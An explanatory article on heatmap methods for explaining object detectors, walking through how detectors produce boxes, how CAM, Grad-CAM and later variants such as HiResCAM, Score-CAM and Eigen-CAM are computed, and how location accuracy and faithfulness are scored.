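# Class activation maps as fast explanations for object detectors, compared with LIME

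## Object detectors, heatmaps and how heatmaps are scored

Object detection is the task of working out what objects are in an image and where they are (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025, *Explaining What Machines See*). An object detector takes in a photograph, video frame or medical scan and outputs a list of detections, each with a box, a class label such as "dog" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver assistance, medical imaging and security systems all use detectors. Most detectors are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and they don't give reasons for their detections. For example, a radiologist whose detector marks a tumour can see the box, but not what in the scan led to it.

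The usual way to explain a detector's output is a heatmap, an overlay that shows how important each part of the image is to that output. Activation methods build the heatmap from values that the network computes anyway. The best known are class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor, Grad-CAM. Masking methods, such as LIME and SHAP, hide parts of the image, run the detector again and measure how the output changes. Activation methods are far faster, but it is harder to determine whether their heatmaps are as good, because that depends on what a detector computes and how heatmap quality is defined.

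### From an image to a list of boxes

A typical detector passes an image, such as a 1000 × 600 pixel photograph of two dogs on a lawn, through three parts: the backbone, the neck and the head.

The backbone is a convolutional network that turns the image into feature maps. Each of its layers slides small filters across the output of the layer before. Developers usually take a network that already classifies images well and remove its last layer; *MMDetection* (2019), a widely used detection toolbox, gives the example of ResNet-50 without its final fully connected layer. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter, or channel, produces, and each cell corresponds to a region of the image. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector in which neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart, so the photograph shrinks to a grid of about 60 by 40. With the larger of the paper's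 two backbones, the layer that proposes boxes uses a patch of the image 228 pixels across at every position, so the lawn around a dog can affect the dog's score.

The neck combines feature maps from different depths of the backbone. Its most common form is the feature pyramid, a set of grids from fine to coarse. The FCOS detector (Tian, Shen and colleagues, *FCOS*, 2019) has five pyramid levels, with cells 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels apart according to *LipSSD* (2026). For the photograph of the dogs, the finest grid has 125 by 75 cells and the coarsest about 8 by 5. The detector uses the fine levels for small objects and the coarse levels for large ones.

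At every cell of every level, the FCOS head predicts a score for each class, the distances from that point to the four sides of a box, and a "centerness" value, which is high near the middle of an object. This produces roughly 12,600 candidate boxes for an image of two dogs. YOLO, a family of detectors built for speed, works in a similar way, but most versions add an objectness score to each box, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class rather than background.

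FCOS and YOLO are one-stage detectors, which go straight from feature maps to labelled boxes. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. Its region proposal network starts from nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each cell (three sizes in three shapes), which makes about 20,000 for an image of this size. The network gives each anchor an objectness score and adjusts its edges. The best few hundred proposals go on to the second stage, which pools the features inside each one, assigns a class and corrects the box again. To measure how much the objectness score contributes, Ren and colleagues tested one version of the detector, which reached a mean average precision (the standard accuracy figure for detectors) of 55.1% with the 100 top-scoring proposals and 44.6% with 100 drawn at random. Two-stage detectors have traditionally been more accurate but slower than one-stage detectors.

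Both kinds produce many boxes for the same dog because, as *Detective* (2020) points out, their training does not explicitly require one box per object. Removing the duplicates requires a measure of how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, it drops to 0.33.

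Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to remove duplicate detections. It sorts the candidates by confidence and keeps the top one. It then goes down the list and keeps each box unless its IoU with a box already kept exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Together with a minimum confidence, this cuts thousands of candidates to two detections, one per dog. NMS assumes that boxes with a large overlap show the same object, so in a crowd it can discard a correct box around a person who stands partly behind someone else. Basic NMS does not alter the boxes it keeps, so each final detection can be traced to one cell or proposal, where an explanation can start.

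### Why a detector is harder to explain than a classifier

An image classifier gives one score per class for the whole picture. Heatmap methods need a single number to explain, called the target score. For a picture that the classifier labelled "dog", the target score is the score for "dog".

A detector has no such obvious number. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a vector of four box coordinates, an objectness score where the detector has one, and a probability for each class. With the 80 classes of COCO, the standard set of everyday photographs for testing detectors, that makes 85 numbers per candidate. Anyone explaining a detection has to choose which of these numbers, or which combination of them, represents it.

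Both families of methods have trouble with multiple outputs. The original Grad-CAM weights whole feature maps by their importance to a class, so on the photograph of the lawn it tends to highlight both dogs, whichever box is being explained. When a masking method hides part of the image, the detector produces a new list of boxes in slightly different places, and the method must decide which of them, if any, corresponds to the original detection. D-RISE, the masking method that Petsiuk and colleagues built for detectors, compares the original detection with every new one and takes the closest match.

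A person looking at the heatmap may also want to know why the detector chose this class or why the box has these edges. For a television that a detector had labelled "microwave", D-RISE heatmaps showed that the error came from the context around the set. In a picture with an umbrella, the handle had stretched the box too far, an error unrelated to the label. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, computed separate heatmaps for the class score and for each box coordinate. The class heatmaps concentrated on the central areas of an object and the coordinate heatmaps on its extent, so an explanation of the label does not also explain the box.

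The remaining question is which object the detector found. This hardly arises for a classifier, but it matters when boxes overlap. For example, a reviewer may need to check that a box belongs to the woman at the back and not to the man in front of her. Zhao and Chan use "object discrimination" for explaining which object was detected and "object specification" for explaining its class. A heatmap that highlights every dog in an image may adequately explain the label "dog", but it doesn't help distinguish one detection from another. That requires a per-detection explanation, which explains a single box.

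### Reading the network or only its answers

White-box methods, which include all activation methods, need access to the network's feature maps, weights or gradients. Gradients measure how much an output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Black-box methods, such as LIME, SHAP and D-RISE, only send in images and read the resulting detections. They can therefore be used on commercial detectors available only as online services, and on architectures developed after the method. They take longer to run because the detector must process each masked copy of the image separately.

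The terms "white box" and "black box" are used in different ways. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad apply them to models, so that a short decision tree is a white box and any deep network is a black box. Some authors also call a method black-box if it works on any network whose gradients they can compute, a usage that the D-RISE paper rejects. Activation and masking methods also overlap. Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is an activation method, but it uses each feature map from inside the network as a mask on the image and runs the model again to determine that map's weight, so it requires some of the computation that masking does.

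### How researchers score a heatmap

Two heatmaps of the same detection can disagree yet look equally convincing. Four scores for heatmaps are common in the literature on detectors. Two compare the heatmap with what human annotators drew, and the other two compare it with the model's behaviour.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It scores only the highest point of the heatmap, which is a hit if it lies on the annotated object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses. A heatmap that peaks on a dog is a hit even if the rest of it covers the background. In the original version, for classifiers, any object of the right class counts. Zhao and Chan, who score individual detections, require the peak to fall on the particular object detected, so a peak on another dog is a miss. Photographers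 tend to put their subject in the middle, which makes hits easier to get. Always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, and 27.7% on the more cluttered COCO.

The energy-based pointing game, which Wang and colleagues introduced along with Score-CAM, takes the whole heatmap into account. It adds up the heatmap values inside the annotated box and divides by the total over the image:

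energy-based score = (sum inside the box) / (sum inside the box + sum outside it)

If the heatmap's values add up to 200 and those inside the dog's box add up to 150, the score is 0.75. A flat heatmap's score equals the share of the image that the box covers, so large objects inflate every method's score. Wang and colleagues left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame.

Deletion and insertion need no human annotations. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined both for classifiers. Deletion blanks out pixels in order, from the highest heatmap value to the lowest, and records the model's score along the way. The metric is the area under the curve of score against fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. For example, if the confidence in a dog starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero by the time a fifth of the pixels are gone, the area is 0.09.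 If the line reaches zero only at the last pixel, the area is 0.45. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back, most important first, so a larger area is better. A heatmap does well if, for example, restoring its top tenth of pixels brings the dog's confidence back to 0.8. Some authors subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

Researchers must choose what to put in place of missing pixels. *RISE* warns that a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain grey canvas for a balloon, so it starts insertion from a blurred image. *BSED* (2023) starts from a black one, and Zhao and Chan delete pixels by replacing them with random values. For detectors, researchers must also choose which score to track. Zhao and Chan track the confidence of the prediction, while *D-RISE* tracks the similarity between the original detection and its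 closest match, which takes into account the position of the box as well as the class.

The two pointing games measure location accuracy, which is how much of the heatmap falls on the annotated object. Deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025), a framework for evaluating explanations of detectors, sorts the four scores the same way.

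Location accuracy is not the same as faithfulness, because a detector may rely on more than the object itself. *RISE* gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points for doing so. *D-RISE* found similar behaviour in a detector. Its heatmaps, averaged over all detected sinks in COCO, had high values above the sink. The detector had learned to use the tap, which the annotators had not counted as part of the sink. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) likewise cautions that the pointing games are less useful when a detector draws on regions outside the box.

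A heatmap can also score well without explaining the detection, and this is easy with detectors because their output already includes a box. A program that coloured in that box would score very well on the energy-based pointing game whenever the detection was accurate.

The two kinds of score are therefore more useful together. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends combining them to catch models that have learned an effective but counterintuitive cue, because the heatmap then scores well against the model but poorly against the annotation. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Zhao and Chan retrained a detector to confine each heatmap to its own object, the energy-based score for boxes rose from 73.1% to 79.6%, while the insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7.

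## How class activation maps are computed

Nearly all activation methods multiply the feature maps of a convolutional layer by weights, add up the results and resize the sum to match the image. Jung and Oh (2021) point out in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that the quality of the heatmap depends on the weights, because the feature maps are the same for every method. Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, where the target score is a class score. For a detector, the target can be the score of a box instead.

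### CAM: an exact split of the class score

The original method, CAM, takes its weights directly from the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that convolutional layers keep information about where things are in an image, but that the fully connected layers at the end of many classifiers lose it. They therefore used networks with very little after the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average. A single fully connected layer then computes a score for each class. To score "dog", for example, it multiplies each average by a weight learned for that class and adds up the products. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

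Suppose a toy network has two channels and a grid of four cells. The first channel responds to fur and the second to wheels, and their weights for "dog" are 2 and −1. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (fur) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
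| Channel 2 (wheels) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × channel 1 − channel 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 6 |

If the network pools first, the score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. One can also apply the weights cell by cell and add up the cells afterwards: 6 + 2 + 0 − 2, which is 6 again. In symbols, if Aₖ(i,j) is the value of channel k in cell (i,j), wₖ is that channel's weight for the class and S is the class score, then

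S = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j) = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

The inner sum on the right, M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j), is the class activation map. Because Zhou and colleagues set the layer's constant term to zero, the map's values add up to the class score, so each value is the exact contribution of its cell. In the toy network, the cell with the wheels lowers the "dog" score by 2 points.

The two orders of addition give the same result only because everything after the feature maps is linear. If there were another layer, with a nonlinearity in between, the effect of one cell would depend on the values in the other cells, and there would be no single correct way to divide the score among the cells.

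The split is also exact only on the grid. Zhou and colleagues used grids of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the photograph. Each cell also responds to its surroundings, so a high value on the lawn beside a dog may be due to the dog.

Each class has its own weights, so each class gets its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, while the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

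To compute the maps, Zhou and colleagues had to change existing classifiers. They removed the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, the pooling step and a new output layer, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The classification error of VGGnet, a standard network of the time, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of the older AlexNet rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

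In return, the retrained classifiers could locate objects without being trained on bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest area in which the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. After they did some tuning of this rule, their best network failed to name and locate the object within five guesses in 37.1% of test images. When trained on human-drawn boxes, AlexNet failed in 34.2% and the stronger GoogLeNet in 26.7%.

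### Grad-CAM: gradients instead of learned weights

A network that ends in several fully connected layers has no single weight per feature map that CAM could use. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients instead, which exist for any network whose output is a differentiable function of its feature maps. Grad-CAM needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Choose a target score, such as the score for "dog" before the softmax, and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
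2. Run the image through the network once and keep that layer's feature maps.
3. Work backwards from the target score to the layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
4. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is the weight of that channel.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
6. Replace negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU.
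7. Stretch the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale the values for display.

If gₖ(i,j) is the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ(i,j), and Z is the number of cells in the grid, steps 4 to 6 are

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i,j)

heatmap(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j) )

On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map after rescaling. The network averages the Z cells of each feature map to compute the score, so the gradient at every cell is the channel's learned weight divided by Z. Averaging these identical gradients gives the same value, and step 7 removes the constant factor 1/Z when it rescales the map. Grad-CAM is therefore a generalisation of CAM, but the score can be split exactly among the cells only on networks of the original design.

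The first step allows many choices of target, which is why the method transfers to detectors. Selvaraju and colleagues also explained words in image captions and answers to questions about pictures. The target can even be the difference between two scores. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, describes Finer-CAM, a variant that explains why one class scored higher than a similar one, such as a closely related species of bird. Small differences in the target also affect the map. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found software that takes gradients of the probability after the softmax instead of the raw score. The probability of "dog" rises when the score for "cat" falls, so a map built on it mixes evidence for the dog with evidence against the other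 classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from the heatmaps, much as Zhou and colleagues had, and found that removing the ReLU in step 6 raised the error rate from 59.7% to 75.0%. They reasoned that negative areas probably belong to other objects in the picture. However, because the ReLU sets these areas to zero, a reader of the heatmap can't tell an area that made no difference from one that counted against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed reversing the sign of the gradients to produce a separate map of the areas whose removal would increase the network's confidence.

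Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has a small grid. In VGG-16, the version of VGGnet used in most of these experiments, it has 14 × 14 cells. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to help outline objects, they missed thin bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps were progressively worse at locating objects.

To test faithfulness, the same team covered one patch at a time in 2,510 images and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the patches. Grad-CAM did better than the earlier methods in the comparison, but its correlation was still weak.

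### What averaging the gradients loses

Most later variants change step 4. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected in *Grad-CAM++* that averaging the gradients favours patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different parts or instances of an object, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the gradient is 1 in each active cell and 0 elsewhere, the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns almost vanish from the heatmap. This could happen to a second dog seen from a different angle.

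Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient of its own:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αₖ(i,j) · ReLU( gₖ(i,j) )

With coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, the three maps in the example would each get a weight of 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived a general formula for the coefficients from second and third derivatives of the score. The formula simplifies enough that the method, like Grad-CAM, needs only one backward pass.

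Lerma and Lucas showed that the coefficients have very little effect in practice. In the form that most software uses, each coefficient is 1 / (2 + the cell's gradient × the sum of the feature map). The product in the denominator is usually tiny. For one image on VGG-16, it lay mostly between −0.2 and 0.15, which puts the coefficients between about 0.48 and 0.53, and 10,000 further images gave similar results. If every coefficient is about 1/2, the three maps in the example keep their ratio of 15 to 4 to 2, so the method does not make the correction it was designed to make. Occasionally the denominator comes close to zero, and Lerma and Lucas recorded one coefficient of about −1.4 million.

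They also objected to the derivation, which has only one equation per class for thousands of unknown coefficients and treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps. Yet Grad-CAM++ often outperforms Grad-CAM. To find out why, Lerma and Lucas multiplied 4,219 images by their heatmaps, so that only the highlighted parts stayed visible, and measured the probability of the correct class. This probability was about 25% higher, in relative terms, with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM, but only 1% to 6% higher than with a version of Grad-CAM that ignores negative gradients. Most of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out the negative gradients, which takes one extra operation.

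LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, does away with the single weight per channel. It multiplies the value in each cell by the gradient in that same cell, if the gradient is positive. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which compares several activation methods, gives the formula in this form:

heatmap(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU( gₖ(i,j) ) · Aₖ(i,j) )

Having a weight per cell makes earlier layers usable. A channel in an early layer may respond to edges of a certain slope anywhere in the picture, both on a dog and on the fence behind it. A single weight for the channel raises or lower both together, while a weight per cell can keep the dog's edges and drop the fence's. Jiang and colleagues combine maps from several layers, using late layers for the object's rough position and early layers for its details. They designed LayerCAM to locate and outline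 objects more precisely and evaluated it on those tasks, so their results are evidence of location accuracy more than of faithfulness.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, made a more serious charge against averaging: it can highlight places that the model did not use. Their own method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient, like LayerCAM, but keeps the negative gradients:

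heatmap(i,j) = Σₖ gₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

A single feature map with four cells shows the difference. Two opposite corners are equally active, but the gradient is positive in one and negative in the other.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
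| LayerCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.125 and multiplies the whole map by that average, so it highlights both corners equally. HiResCAM gives 4 for the top-left corner, which raises the score, and −2 for the bottom-right corner, which lowers it. A radiologist who saw the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the model had relied on both corners, when the bottom-right one was evidence against the finding. Leaving out the negative gradients before averaging doesn't help, because every cell is still multiplied by the same average.

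In this example, the LayerCAM and HiResCAM maps look the same once the negative value is set to zero for display, but with more channels they can differ. If one channel contributes 4 in a cell and another contributes −6, HiResCAM adds them to get −2, and the cell stays dark. LayerCAM discards the −6 before adding, so the cell lights up even though its net effect was to lower the score.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact under one condition: the method must use the last convolutional layer, and a single fully connected layer must follow it. The proof is short. In such a network, the class score is

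S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j) + b

with a separate learned weight for every cell of every channel and a constant b. The gradient in a cell is simply that cell's weight, so the products in the HiResCAM formula are the very terms that the network adds up to get the score. Grad-CAM replaces the weights of a channel with their average, and the average does not occur anywhere in the network's calculation. If global average pooling comes before the last layer, all the weights within a channel are equal and averaging them changes nothing. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Ordinary ResNets and DenseNets are built this way, so the problem does not affect them at that layer.

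Detector heads generally do not meet the condition. FCOS has several convolutional layers with nonlinearities between its feature pyramid and its scores, and the original Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone has two fully connected layers before the output layer. According to Draelos and Carin, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks like these, and they knew of no gradient-based method that did. HiResCAM could be applied to the last layer of a one-stage head, where the score is a linear function of the layer's inputs. The resulting map would be exact but nearly useless, because it would mark only the cell or small group of cells where the detector computed the score.

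Their experiments used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could disagree. The distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions was above zero for all 20 object classes, and on ResNet-34 it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as the proof guarantees. On chest CT scans with lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart and the body wall. The scans and the model were the same, so someone checking that model with Grad-CAM might have rejected it for a mistake it had not made.

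People nevertheless tended to prefer the less faithful Grad-CAM maps. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to paid online workers, who did not know which method had produced each map. For dogs, 53% of the answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the dog, and 26% rated the HiResCAM map as more focused. On ResNet-34, Grad-CAM maps also overlapped better with human outlines of the objects, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the heatmap over more of the object, which improves location accuracy even when the model used only part of the object.

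### Weights from masked images: Score-CAM

All of these weights depend on gradients, and a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. This causes a problem called saturation. Suppose a score rises with a channel's activity until that activity reaches 3, then stays flat. At an activity of 5, the gradient is zero, even though switching the channel off would undo the whole rise. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) adds that gradients are often noisy and sometimes zero throughout.

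Wang and colleagues gave an example of misleading Grad-CAM weights. They took three feature maps with weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, used each one to mask the image, and measured how much the visible part raised the target score. The map with the largest weight, which covered the head, raised the score the least.

Score-CAM finds each channel's weight by masking the image. It enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the areas where the channel was active stay visible. It then runs the network on the masked image. The channel's weight is the target score for the masked image minus the target score for a blank baseline image. The weighted sum and the ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM.

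The network therefore has to run once for every channel. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer and ResNet-50 has 2,048, so one heatmap takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one. This removes most of the speed advantage over masking methods. Later variants reduce the number of passes. For example, Eshghi and colleagues describe one that uses gradients to select the most promising channels and runs the network only for those, which made it about eight times faster on CLIP, a large model that links images and text.

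Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by hiding the half of the pixels with the lowest heatmap values and measuring the drop in the class score. The average drop was 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test probably favours Score-CAM, which also uses the scores of partly hidden images to choose its weights. The choice of target score mattered too. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights came from raw scores, but only the cat when they came from probabilities.

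Ablation-CAM measures each channel's importance by switching it off inside the network, again with one pass per channel. Jung and Oh treated each channel as a player in a game whose payoff is the class score. Each channel's fair share of the payoff is its Shapley value, the average change in the score when that channel joins, over every order in which the channels could join. Computing exact values for hundreds of channels is infeasible in most networks, but their method, LIFT-CAM, approximates them in a single backward pass. According to Eshghi and colleagues, LIFT-CAM had better insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

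Weighting each channel by its Shapley value still doesn't divide the score fairly among locations, because the Shapley value already includes how active the channel was, and multiplying by the feature map counts that activity a second time. In the toy network with fur and wheels, switching off the fur channel lowers the score by 8 and switching off the wheel channel raises it by 2, so their Shapley values are 8 and −2. With these as weights, the four cells get 24, 8, 0 and −4, while their true contributions are 6, 2, 0 and −2. The map therefore counts the wheels a sixth as much as the strongest patch of fur, instead of a third.

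### Eigen-CAM: a map with no target score

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, dropped the target score altogether. Eigen-CAM looks for the dominant pattern in the feature maps, whatever the network goes on to do with it. Arrange the layer's output as a matrix O with one row per cell and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, factors it into

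O = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V are mixtures of channels, ordered by how much of the layer's activity each accounts for. The heatmap is the projection of every cell onto the first mixture, V₁:

heatmap = O V₁

For example, three cells with two channels might have the values (3, 4), (0, 0) and (6, 8). Wherever the channels are active, their values are in the ratio 3 to 4, so V₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and the heatmap values are 5, 0 and 10. In a photograph with one prominent object, many channels tend to be active together on that object, so the first mixture highlights it. The calculation needs one forward pass and no gradients, so it is convenient for detectors whose post-processing blocks gradients.

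Muhammad and Yeasin reported that boxes drawn from Eigen-CAM maps had an error rate of 47.7% on VGG-16, against 56.5% for Grad-CAM. The comparison favors Eigen-CAM because they scored it on all images, regardless of class. Under the benchmark's usual rules, a box counts as correct only if the predicted class is also right, so Grad-CAM's error rate includes the roughly 30% of images that VGG-16 misclassified. Even with this advantage, Eigen-CAM had a higher error rate than CAM on ResNet-101 (55.3% against 48.3%).

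Muhammad and Yeasin's other main result concerns adversarial images, which contain small changes, invisible to people, that make a network predict the wrong class. They altered photographs with an attack called DeepFool until VGG-16 changed its label. In the two examples they show, the Grad-CAM maps changed noticeably, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still covered the object. They call this robustness and infer that the attack mainly affected the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Two images are little evidence for that, but the stability is plausible because Eigen-CAM does not use those layers.

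For the same reason, an Eigen-CAM map cannot explain the label. An explanation of a label has to change when the reasons for the label change, but the maps for the original and altered photographs were nearly the same even though the network gave them different labels. Replacing every weight after the chosen layer with a random number would make the labels meaningless but leave the Eigen-CAM map unchanged.

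Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test on Grad-CAM and also described it as robust. They altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", and the maps still highlighted the two animals, although the network now gave both classes a probability of almost zero. This stability is easier to defend because each map had a stated target. The "boxer" map showed where the remaining evidence for "boxer" was, and a map for "airliner" would have had different weights. Eigen-CAM has no target, so it produces one map per image, which is the same for every class and for every box that a detector draws.

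That map can still help show what the convolutional layers detected. Muhammad and Yeasin show a photograph of a collie that VGG-16 labelled "dogsled", with "collie" in second place. The Eigen-CAM map covered the dog, which suggests that the network had detected the animal and the error arose later, but the map does not show what led to "dogsled". Eshghi and colleagues likewise list Eigen-CAM's independence from the class as a strength when the final layers fail, and its inability to distinguish between classes as the drawback.

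## Tying an activation map to a single detection

Grad-CAM can take the score of a single box as its target, for example the "dog" score of the left-hand box in a photograph of two dogs, but its heatmap still tends to cover both dogs. To explain one detection, an activation method has to find the numbers in the network that belong to that box and keep the box's location while building the map.

### Why Grad-CAM highlights every object of a class

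A classifier's "dog" score depends on the whole image, so its gradient spreads over every dog in it. A detector computes a box's score at one cell or from one proposal, so the gradient is largest around that place and small or zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM discards this location information by averaging the gradient over the grid and multiplying the whole feature map by the result.

Suppose a row of four cells has one channel that responds to dogs, with a dog at each end.

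| | Left dog | Lawn | Lawn | Right dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient of the left box's score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the right box's score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM for the left box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM for the right box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map × gradient, cell by cell, for the left box | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients for the two dogs' boxes both average 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both boxes the same map. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient, which gives each dog a different map.

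*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) includes an example from the detector YOLOv2 in which Grad-CAM highlighted three boats when the target was only the rightmost one. The paper attributes this to the summation over locations and proposes a modified version, DetGrad-CAM. Zhao and Chan judged that this line of work still explained categories, not individual objects. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) also attributes the problem to the summation and proposes FullGrad-CAM, which keeps the spatial information in the gradients.

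### Tracing a box back to its scores

Whatever the method does with the gradient, it first needs the right starting point. Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining YOLO*, showed how to find it in Tiny YOLOv3, a small detector that they had trained to recognise people, cycles, cars, trucks and trains, mostly from vehicle cameras. The detector has two heads, for objects of different sizes. The method works as follows:

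1. Take a box from the final output and reverse the non-maximum suppression to find the head and the output neurons (single numbers in the last layer) that produced it.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron for the detected class with respect to the feature maps one layer below.
3. Weight the feature maps with these gradients, average over the channels and enlarge the result to the size of the image, 416 × 416 pixels.
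4. Do the same for the objectness neuron.

For a correctly detected pedestrian in a street scene, the class map was strong mostly on people, including the detected one, while the objectness map was strong wherever the network detected a possible object of any kind. Neither map singled out the pedestrian in the box. Separate maps can still help with a false detection, because they show whether the detector identified the area as an object at all or only gave it the wrong label.

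The architecture explains why. The last layer is a 1 × 1 convolution, which means that it computes the "person" score of a cell by multiplying the channel values in that cell by learned weights and adding them up. If the target is this raw score, its gradient equals the weights in the box's own cell and zero in all other cells. Averaging over the Z cells of the grid gives the same weights divided by Z, so the map is

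heatmap(i,j) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

Apart from constants, the heatmap is the raw "person" score that the head computes for each cell. It shows where the head detects people, which is useful but has little to do with the particular box. YOLOv3 heads have a separate set of weights for each anchor shape, so all "person" boxes from the same head and anchor shape get the same map after rescaling.

### How scaling changes the reading

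Grad-CAM software usually stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This makes faint maps visible but also makes weak evidence look as strong as strong evidence. Kirchknopf and colleagues compared this default with using one scale for all the detections in an image and with using one scale for a whole set of images.

For example, suppose the weighted sums peak at 8 for a pedestrian and at 1 for a mistaken detection in the same image, the highest value in the dataset is 10 and the lowest is always 0. The peaks in the finished heatmaps are then:

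| Scaling | Pedestrian | Mistaken detection |
|---|---|---|
| Per detection | 1 | 1 |
| Per image | 1 | 0.125 |
| Per dataset | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Kirchknopf and colleagues give the example of a detector that mistook a red poster for a truck, apparently because of a rectangular block of white text on it. When the objectness and class maps were scaled per detection, both were strong, as if the detector had made the mistake with high confidence. When they were scaled across the whole dataset, both became faint, which is consistent with low confidence. Kirchknopf and colleagues describe the faint maps but do not print them, and they do not count how often scaling exposes a false detection across their 3,470 street images.

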